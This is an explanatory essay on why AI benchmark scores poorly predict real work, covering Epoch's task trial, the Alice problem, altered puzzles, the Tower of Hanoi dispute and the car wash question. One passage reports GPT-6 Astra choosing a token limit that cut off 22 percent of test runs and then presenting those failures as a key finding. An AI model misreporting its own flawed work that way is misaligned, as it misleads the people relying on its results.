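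Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65 percent.

Newer versions of both models came out within weeks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

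Based on benchmark scores, we would not have expected this difference. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

| Model | Benchmark index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
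| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index but got no better at Epoch's work, while Anthropic's gained eight points and got much better at it.

One reason is that a combined score doesn't show which subjects a model is good at, just as a student's average doesn't. Lee breaks the index down for the October models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The higher mathematics score is little use to an employer who needs software written.

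Hong and colleagues suggest further reasons. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the benchmarks, as Sutskever suspected. Many benchmarks also compare models with earlier models rather than with people. In the October trial, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

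In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set a limit on how many tokens they could use. It set the limit so low that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra could probably have explained why a run that is cut short is weak evidence of a model's ability, which would make its mistake similar to GPT-4o's broken rhyme. But nobody asked it to, so we can't be sure that it had the relevant concept.

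Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to catch these problems when they check their own drafts.

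### How far the trial can take us

A model that scores 65 percent may not be able to do 65 percent of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the score may come from the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the October results. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each independently with probability 0.82, it will meet all ten only about 14 percent of the time. At 0.65, the figure is about 1 percent. In practice mistakes tend to occur together, so the true figures would be higher, but a model can still meet most requirements and almost never finish a task.

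The Remote Labor Index scores AI systems only on finished work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best system met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's trials. The score has risen quickly but is still low, which supports Epoch's finding that models can be near the top of many benchmarks and still produce work that a client would turn down.

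But how the models rank depends on the work they are given. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, finance, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, and a law firm would have little reason to prefer Epoch's ranking to theirs. They did, however, find Astra bad at software engineering.

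Epoch's trial is also too small to measure the difference between the two models precisely. Suppose the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a measured gap of 17 points would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from almost zero to more than 30. One attempt per task also doesn't show whether Astra would choose a bad token limit every time or only occasionally.

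These limits matter less for the broader finding. The two models at the top of the index never met Epoch's standard, so high benchmark scores don't guarantee acceptable work. The index does seem to separate strong models from weak ones. In October, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even on the clearly defined tasks, and the best of them also score below the leading models on benchmarks. The index is much less useful for choosing between top models with similar scores, or for deciding whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.

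Benchmarks made from realistic tasks only partly solve this. Brand and Burnham reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession. Epoch's own tasks are less self-contained, but the models had to do them alone, whereas an employee can ask a colleague what a chart is for or send a bad draft back to a model.

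The choice of tasks also makes it less surprising that no model met the standard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing the tasks that remain, even as they do more of Epoch's work.

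## The Alice problem and other altered puzzles

In Epoch's trial, each model had one attempt at each task, and people had to judge the results. A riddle whose answer is a single number is easier to study, because researchers can ask it hundreds of times, change one detail and count the correct answers. The Alice problem is one such riddle. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

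The answer is seven, because he has the same six sisters as Alice, and Alice is his sister too. In general, if Alice has *M* sisters, her brother has *M* + 1, however many brothers there are. (We have to assume that all the children have the same parents.)

In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues reported that most of the leading models of the time usually got the Alice problem wrong. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), the same team added early reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All of these models are now out of date, but the method is still useful because it can distinguish between explanations that a single wrong answer leaves open.

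### Four versions of one question

Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions of the problem. Alice had 3 brothers and 6 sisters, 4 brothers and 2 sisters, 1 brother and 4 sisters, or 4 brothers and 1 sister. They also varied the instructions, telling the model just to solve the problem, to think carefully and double-check its work, or to write only the answer. They ran at least 30 trials for every combination of model, version and instructions.

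With no limit on answer length, GPT-4o was right 59 percent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent. Most of the others stayed well below 40 percent, and two, Command R+ and Qwen1.5-72B, were never right.

The averages hide large differences between the versions. With all three sets of instructions, GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never when she had 1 brother and 4 sisters.

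Chance cannot explain a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between these two versions. Nezhurina and colleagues asked GPT-4 each version 60 times with each set of instructions. If its true success rate had been 48 percent on every version, each measured rate would have had a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points, and two versions would rarely have differed by more than 18 points.

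In another round, the researchers added the sentence "Alice is female". The problem already calls Alice "she", but average scores rose, especially for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The gaps between versions remained. GPT-4o was right nearly every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 2 sisters or 4 brothers and 1 sister, and did much worse on the other two versions.

GPT-4o did badly on two of the four versions, and both give Alice more sisters than brothers. The order in which the siblings are mentioned doesn't seem to explain this, since GPT-4o did well on one of the two versions that mention the sisters first and badly on the other. Four versions are too few to tell whether the larger number of sisters is the reason, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of diversity in their variations as a key limitation.

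### What a single wrong answer leaves open

A screenshot of a model failing the Alice problem shows only that the model can fail it. The failure might be a lapse, or the model might have trouble with that particular wording or with every problem of that kind.

The researchers had to score each version separately to rule out a lapse. A model that averages 50 percent across four versions might get each one right about half the time, or it might always solve two and always miss the other two. GPT-4 was closer to the second pattern. On versions with low success rates, the models' most common answers were wrong, so a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped. The failures were systematic, even though the same model could solve the problem with other numbers.

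Rewording the question shows whether one phrase causes the errors. The researchers wrote a version about both Alice and Bob, and another about male and female friends instead of siblings, with an extra statement to prevent misunderstandings. Overall success rates changed, but they still varied widely with the numbers in the question.

The researchers also needed to know whether the models lacked some simpler skill that the problem requires. They kept the description of Alice's family and asked easier questions about it:

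- How many brothers does Alice's sister have?
- How many siblings does Alice have?
- How many girls are there in total?

Most models got nearly all of these right, including models that had never solved the original. The last question has the same answer as the Alice problem, *M* + 1. So the models could read the numbers, add them and identify Alice as a girl.

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognize that all the versions have the same structure. This fits GPT-4, which could solve some versions but not others. Command R+ failed every version, possibly for the simpler reason that it never switched from Alice's point of view to her brother's. The controls do not rule this out. Only the question about Alice's sister requires a similar switch, and a model can answer it correctly without switching because Alice's sister has the same brothers as Alice.

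The researchers say that adults, and arguably even children, can easily solve the problem. But some people would surely answer six, so an average of 59 percent is hard to interpret without a human baseline. The gaps between versions are easier to interpret, because even if a third of people got the problem wrong, we would not expect people to succeed with one sister and fail with four.

### High scores on harder tests

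Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo scored close to zero on the Alice problem, although they scored close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on MMLU, a large and harder multiple-choice test. A buyer comparing these models by their MMLU scores could not have predicted the low scores on the Alice problem.

Reasoning models did better. Nezhurina and colleagues left out the original problem and used newer versions, including six variations of the one about friends, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the questions in training. The table compares some of the results with scores on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, and MATH-500, a set of advanced high school problems.

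| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends version |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 90% | 53% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69% | 90% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73% | 94% | 0.3% |

The last model is smaller and learned from written-out solutions. It solved almost three quarters of the competition problems and almost none of the questions about friends. A model this good at mathematics can add one, so it probably misread the question in the same way each time.

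Among the eight models for which Nezhurina and colleagues list scores, competition mathematics scores were almost no guide to performance on the easy problem. The rank correlation between AIME and the friends version is about 0.1, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. If abilities were as closely related in models as they are in people, the models that were best at competition mathematics should also have been best at the easy problem. The sample is small, however, and the researchers compiled it to show that high scores do not guarantee success on easy problems.

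OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were exceptions. Both averaged above 70 percent on the newer problems, and their results varied much less between versions of a problem. The researchers could not rule out that similar questions had been in the models' training data.

The researchers had reason to worry that models had seen the Alice problem in training. They published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved nearly all of it. The model also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it failed badly on a version with both names, which was not yet public. To test whether training on the problem could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100 percent on most of the original variations, but it still did poorly on the version with both names.

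This shows only that contamination could explain Claude's results. For that to be the cause, the problem would have had to enter Claude's training data within weeks of publication. Claude might instead have been a better model that did worse when the problem included two names. Either way, anyone who tested it only on the published problem would have thought the weakness was gone.

### Irrelevant facts and puzzles made easy

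In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues altered grade-school word problems from GSM8K to make a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic. They changed names and numbers, and added an irrelevant fact to some problems. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Such additions reduced models' scores by up to 65 percent.

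Changing only the numbers had less effect on strong models. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that GSM-Symbolic shows that GPT-4o handles altered numbers well. If so, a general sensitivity to changed numbers cannot explain why GPT-4o has trouble with some versions of the Alice problem.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about reasoning from the kiwi mistake. People who write school problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so using every number is usually a good strategy. A pupil who subtracted the small kiwis might be using the same strategy. The mistake does show that the model relied on what such problems are usually like instead of working out what happened to the kiwis.

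In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each so that the answer became obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colors either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to end up one color, the other two colors must both fall to zero, which is possible only if the difference between them starts as a multiple of three. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

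In the unpuzzle, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon, so solving it doesn't require noticing anything about multiples of three.

The models did well on the famous puzzles and poorly on the unpuzzles, where they often reused steps from the solution to the original. For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic in a different setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. Every model did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles.

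The disguised version needs the same reasoning, so a model that can solve the problem about football fans but not the one about chameleons has the ability, and its memory of the original interferes. That would be a failure of performance rather than competence. But the models may not have solved all the disguised versions, even though they did better on them, so memory explains at least part of the failure and perhaps not all of it.

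A model might also take the changed number for a typing error, as we might if a friend retold a famous riddle slightly wrong. But a user who meant the changed number would still get a wrong answer, so the model would do better to point out the discrepancy.

### The pull toward familiar text

If the chameleon puzzle appears many times in the training data, its text is usually followed by the argument that the answer is no. The unpuzzle differs from the original by one number. Unless the model gives that number enough weight, its next-token probabilities will be almost the same as for the original, and it will start writing the familiar solution. Each sentence of that solution then makes the next one more likely.

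This explanation is hard to check directly in large models because they learn from so much text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small model from scratch, so he knew exactly what its training data contained. He used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order.

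Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sequence of tokens. The first sixteen describe the starting board, each later token identifies the tile that moves, and a period marks the end. He generated a million random boards, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and used only those solutions to train a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token.

He then tested it on 3,000 new boards. It played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two others a different way and failed on the remaining two. It could not have memorized the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards, and the test boards were not among the million in its training data.

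Next, Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a period. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent, so these were not lapses, and asking again would hardly have helped.

This is because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will most likely include none. Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the solution. The model had learned to make the last move after a long series of moves, but not to recognize that a game could start one move from the end.

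When a person solves hard boards, that is excellent evidence that they can solve easy ones. This inference can fail completely for a system that learns by imitation, as it does for Bhatia's model. The model succeeds on 99.9 percent of random boards, so it would be reasonable but wrong to conclude from its loss on the easiest board that it can't play at all.

Such gaps should be rarer in commercial models than in Bhatia's. Commercial models learn from many kinds of text, including plenty of easy questions, and further training rewards them for correct answers instead of imitation. Bhatia could presumably have fixed his model by adding nearly solved boards to its training data. His experiment shows how a gap can arise, but it doesn't measure how many a large model has.

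The explanation also fits the unpuzzles well, and it fits the kiwis if we think of "use every number" as a familiar pattern. It does not account for why GPT-4 could handle one sister but not four, or why models had trouble counting how often a letter occurs in an ordinary paragraph. Malek and colleagues gave models five attempts at each of twenty short paragraphs. OpenAI's o1 counted correctly at least once for all twenty, GPT-4o for three, and DeepSeek-R1 for only one. These paragraphs have no famous version to recall, so a likelier cause is that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

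### Altered questions in 2026

Newer models do better on altered questions, but they still make mistakes. For *BrainBench* (2026), Tang wrote 100 brainteasers in 20 categories, each aimed at a particular weakness in common sense. Tang ran each brainteaser ten times on eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One asks whether to walk or drive to the lot to return a rental car, much like the better-known car wash question. The worst model, GPT-4o, got 39.7 percent right, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 80.3 percent. Because Tang chose questions that target known weaknesses, a score of 80 percent does not mean the model gets one in five everyday questions wrong.

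Altering the text of hard problems now has little effect on frontier models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed the AIME 2024 problems in 14 ways and tested eight models. The frontier models mostly held up, while the average accuracy of open-weight reasoning models fell by as much as 55 percent. This is evidence that language models don't have to be this fragile, but it doesn't show whether the frontier models reason in a more general way or were trained on more kinds of altered text.

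By November 2026, only 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected from 18 models came from answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. People make such mistakes too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

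## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over missing ability

Researchers can alter a puzzle to change what a model has to notice, or keep the rules and make the puzzle longer. A longer puzzle tests whether a model that follows a method for a few steps can keep following it. In June 2025, an Apple study using longer puzzles started a dispute about whether the failures it found showed a missing ability or a badly designed test.

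The best-known puzzle in the study is the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one.

To move the largest of *n* discs, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 onto the middle peg, then move them again onto the largest disc once it is in place. If *T*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* discs, then *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so two discs take three, three take seven, and *n* take 2^*n* − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, although the method is the same as for three.

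### What the Apple study found

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted puzzles whose difficulty they could control and which were less open to contamination than standard mathematics benchmarks. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three others. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

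The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written working, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, with DeepSeek-V3, which does not. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They analyzed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. The models had no tools, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the easiest puzzles, models that answered without writing out their working did as well as those that wrote it out, or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, writing out the working helped. Beyond a certain puzzle size, neither kind of model solved anything. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs, which take 255 moves.

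The models' working at first got longer as the puzzles grew, but it unexpectedly got shorter near the size at which the models failed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini.

Finally, the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The result is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi than for checker jumping, because the checker jumping algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the right moves.

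Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the study as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks can generalize to cases like those in their training data but tend to break down on other cases. He found it embarrassing that Claude got less than 80 percent of the seven-disc puzzles right and almost none with eight, since a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the game. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the study, told him that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent".

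### Was the answer too long?

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. It argued that the test had confused reasoning with the ability to write long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, but Claude and DeepSeek could write only 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

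The models already failed at eight discs, though, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In someone else's test, a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain short answers and perhaps the drop in the amount of working, but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake in an eight-disc solution typically came around move 40 or 50.

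That is surprisingly early, because the first 127 moves of the eight-disc solution also solve the seven-disc puzzle, except that the stack ends up on the middle peg. Claude could usually make those moves when there were seven discs, so it had not simply reached a limit on the number of moves it could make.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of a single answer caused the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth without breaking a rule. Another retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), found the collapse at roughly seven or eight discs for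 Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. The length of a single answer therefore does not explain the collapse alone.

Mistakes still add up when a model is asked for a few moves at a time, because one wrong move ruins the attempt. An eighth disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so if every move had the same small chance of going wrong, it would roughly square the probability of success. A model that solved 75 percent of seven-disc puzzles would solve about 56 percent of eight-disc puzzles. Claude's success rate fell much further, so it must have made more mistakes per move.

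Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked three models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle and shuffled the disc labels so that the models could not rely on a memorized solution. They also gave the models a rule for choosing which disc to move: write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is in the third position, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew.

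At each step of such a task, a model needs only a few of the earlier tokens, but irrelevant ones also influence it slightly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that these small errors build up in proportion to the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, accuracy is 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)), where *r* measures the noise and *c* is the length of the task. A model that is right 99 percent of the time at one length would be right 68 percent of the time at twice that length, 25 percent at four times and 7 percent at eight times. If the error rate per step were constant, it would still be right 92 percent of the time at eight times the length.

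The formula fits most of the eight tasks they tried, but it fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The noise it describes arises inside the model's calculation, not from drawing tokens at random. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, it still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. Noise that builds up with length also doesn't easily explain why Claude went wrong at move 40 of one puzzle but could get through 127 moves of another. Raju and Netrapalli have shown that a collapse can happen without any failure to find the method, but this probably doesn't explain everything that goes wrong in the Apple study.

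*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves. The system asks a model for one move at a time, gives it only the information needed for that move, and repeats the question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins with probability *p*^*k*/(*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). When *p* is 0.99 and *k* is 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves.

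Relatively small models that did not write out their working were good enough for this. The researchers designed the voting and the division into steps, so the achievement belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone. But it shows that the models could make each move, even though they were not reliable enough to make hundreds in a row.

Newer models can handle harder versions of the puzzle. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still performed well at a level of the Tower of Hanoi where the performance of every other model tested collapsed.

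### Crossings that nobody could make

Lawsen also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs of actors and agents cannot get across under the rules, yet the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them but reply that their main finding stands, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

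The objection doesn't explain the failures at three pairs, but other models may not fail there. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. It could also take 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so no actor is ever without their own agent, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is much shorter but few sequences of crossings work. These results are better evidence of a weakness in planning than the Tower of Hanoi is, because a model can't solve these smaller puzzles by repeating one simple step. But the results come from only ten attempts at each size, and people might find the same puzzles hard.

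### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also replied by asking models for a program that prints the moves. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, but a few lines of code can print them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote correct programs with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate.

A model that can write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi may know the method even if it fails to list the moves. But the program is in many textbooks and code libraries, so the model may have recalled it. Shojaee and colleagues say this is why they did not allow tools. They compare the models to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software can do them. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

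A task with no published solution helps separate recall from the ability to use code. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, generated random formulas and asked models to recover them from data one term at a time. At each step, the model received the terms found so far and had to cancel their effect on the data before identifying the next one. As the number of known terms grew, the accuracy of both small and frontier models collapsed unless they could write and run code.

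Since the formulas were random, the models could not have memorized a program containing the answer. They had to work out what to compute, and they could. The results support Lawsen's view that a model can have a method it cannot carry out by hand. They also support part of Apple's finding, because even frontier models in 2026 became unreliable in long calculations without tools.

### Competence and performance

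The two sides disagree about which of these abilities the test was supposed to measure. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is people's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is what they actually say and understand. Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed", and most get lost in a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased ate was gray". We don't conclude that they lack the grammar, because tiredness or limited memory can explain these mistakes. But if they can't understand a sentence in Mandarin, it is usually because they don't know Mandarin.

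*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how psychologists tell the two kinds of failure apart. Babies drop their toys out of clumsiness, which can make them look ignorant of gravity. But they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

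Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people and machines fairly, with examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, invisible to people, can make a program label it a dog. When the program had to view the picture through a simulated human retina, only changes that also made the cat look more like a dog to people would fool it.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
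- Give each the version of the task that suits it. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning use money for adults and water for rats, because a rat has no use for money.

Some differences remain when researchers follow these rules. In one task, people needed six examples to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. The best of nine image-recognition networks did no better than chance after a million examples, and none of the three rules suggests a reason to discount that failure.

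### What counts as an obstacle

A person solving the Tower of Hanoi normally has the pegs in front of them, while a model without tools has to keep track of every disc through the text it writes. A fair comparison would show the model the position after each move, or have a person dictate 255 moves without looking at pegs. None of the studies in the dispute tested people this way.

Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight discs, but he does not think this excuses the models. He argues that we built computers to be more reliable than people, and that a general AI should be too. This is a good reason to want better models, but it doesn't show that current ones are less capable than humans. He also says that people fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it. But the whole puzzle was already in the model's text. If Raju and Netrapalli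 are right, the model failed to use the relevant part of that text accurately, and more storage would not fix that.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of what humans can do. If we imagine a person who never loses track of a disc, every mistake by a model will look like a difference between models and people.

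A failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if it disappears when we remove an obstacle irrelevant to that ability, and if a person facing the same obstacle would fail too. The impossible river crossings are a clear case, since nobody could have solved them. The Alice problem is different, because its numbers hardly matter to a person but made a large difference to GPT-4.

Whether failing the Tower of Hanoi shows a missing ability depends on which ability we care about. Having to write out 255 moves is an irrelevant obstacle if we want to know whether a model understands how to solve the puzzle, and the model succeeds when it can write a program instead. Writing out the moves is the task itself, however, if we want to know whether it can carry out a long procedure without help. The Apple study showed that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out such procedures, but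 Marcus went too far in treating this as evidence that they could not reason.

### Knowing a method without using it

The distinction can also make a model look better than it is in practice. In Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), several models had to find the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams and reappeared. GPT-4.5 claimed that a 30-move solution was the shortest, but a 15-move solution exists.

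Sotala then asked Claude how it would approach such a puzzle in general. Claude named a suitable algorithm, and when Sotala gave it the actual puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude could solve the puzzle with code, but the original question had not led it to use that method.

Something similar happened when Sotala had Claude write a story about a child of two or three. They first discussed how a child of that age thinks, but the character was still too sophisticated. In a new chat, Claude judged the character to be between four and seven, depending on the scene. When Sotala asked for a rewrite, Claude easily made the child's thoughts more suitable for a toddler.

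*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap in how models reason about other people's beliefs. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it spontaneously, or represent the relevant facts without acting on them. Prompts that guide a model through the reasoning can improve its results, which suggests that it has the ability but doesn't use it spontaneously. Sotala's sliding puzzle also fits this explanation, although it was only an informal test.

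An ability that Claude uses only after the right hint is worth less to someone who wants the puzzle solved than one it uses unprompted. Users must know to ask about algorithms first, which is already part of the work, or they will get the wrong answer. General capability is about how well a system performs, so it must include choosing a suitable method. A benchmark whose prompts specify the method will overestimate how well the model performs without that hint.

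Developers can sometimes supply the hint themselves, by adding it to the instructions a model receives with every question or by training the model to use the method unprompted. Sotala expected companies to fix the published examples and said that success on them would not change his mind, because he thinks the underlying problem is a failure to generalize. It is reasonable to discount that success, since newer models may have been trained on the examples. But if newer models also choose the right method for unpublished puzzles, that would be evidence against his view.

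## The car wash question and the human error rate

Claude knew how to solve Sotala's sliding puzzle but used the method only after a hint. A question that spread in February 2026 raises the same problem without requiring a special method. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 meters away, and they ask, "Should I walk or drive?" They should drive, because the car has to be there.

A Mastodon user called Kévin posted the question on February 15, after trying it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

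### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Within days Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 were right between one and eight times, and 33 were never right.

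A single run would have been misleading for some models. Perplexity's Sonar passed the first run and failed the next ten, while GLM-4.7 failed the first and passed six of the next ten. Sonar's one correct answer also relied on a bad argument, that driving 50 meters pollutes less than walking because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Its later answers included the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

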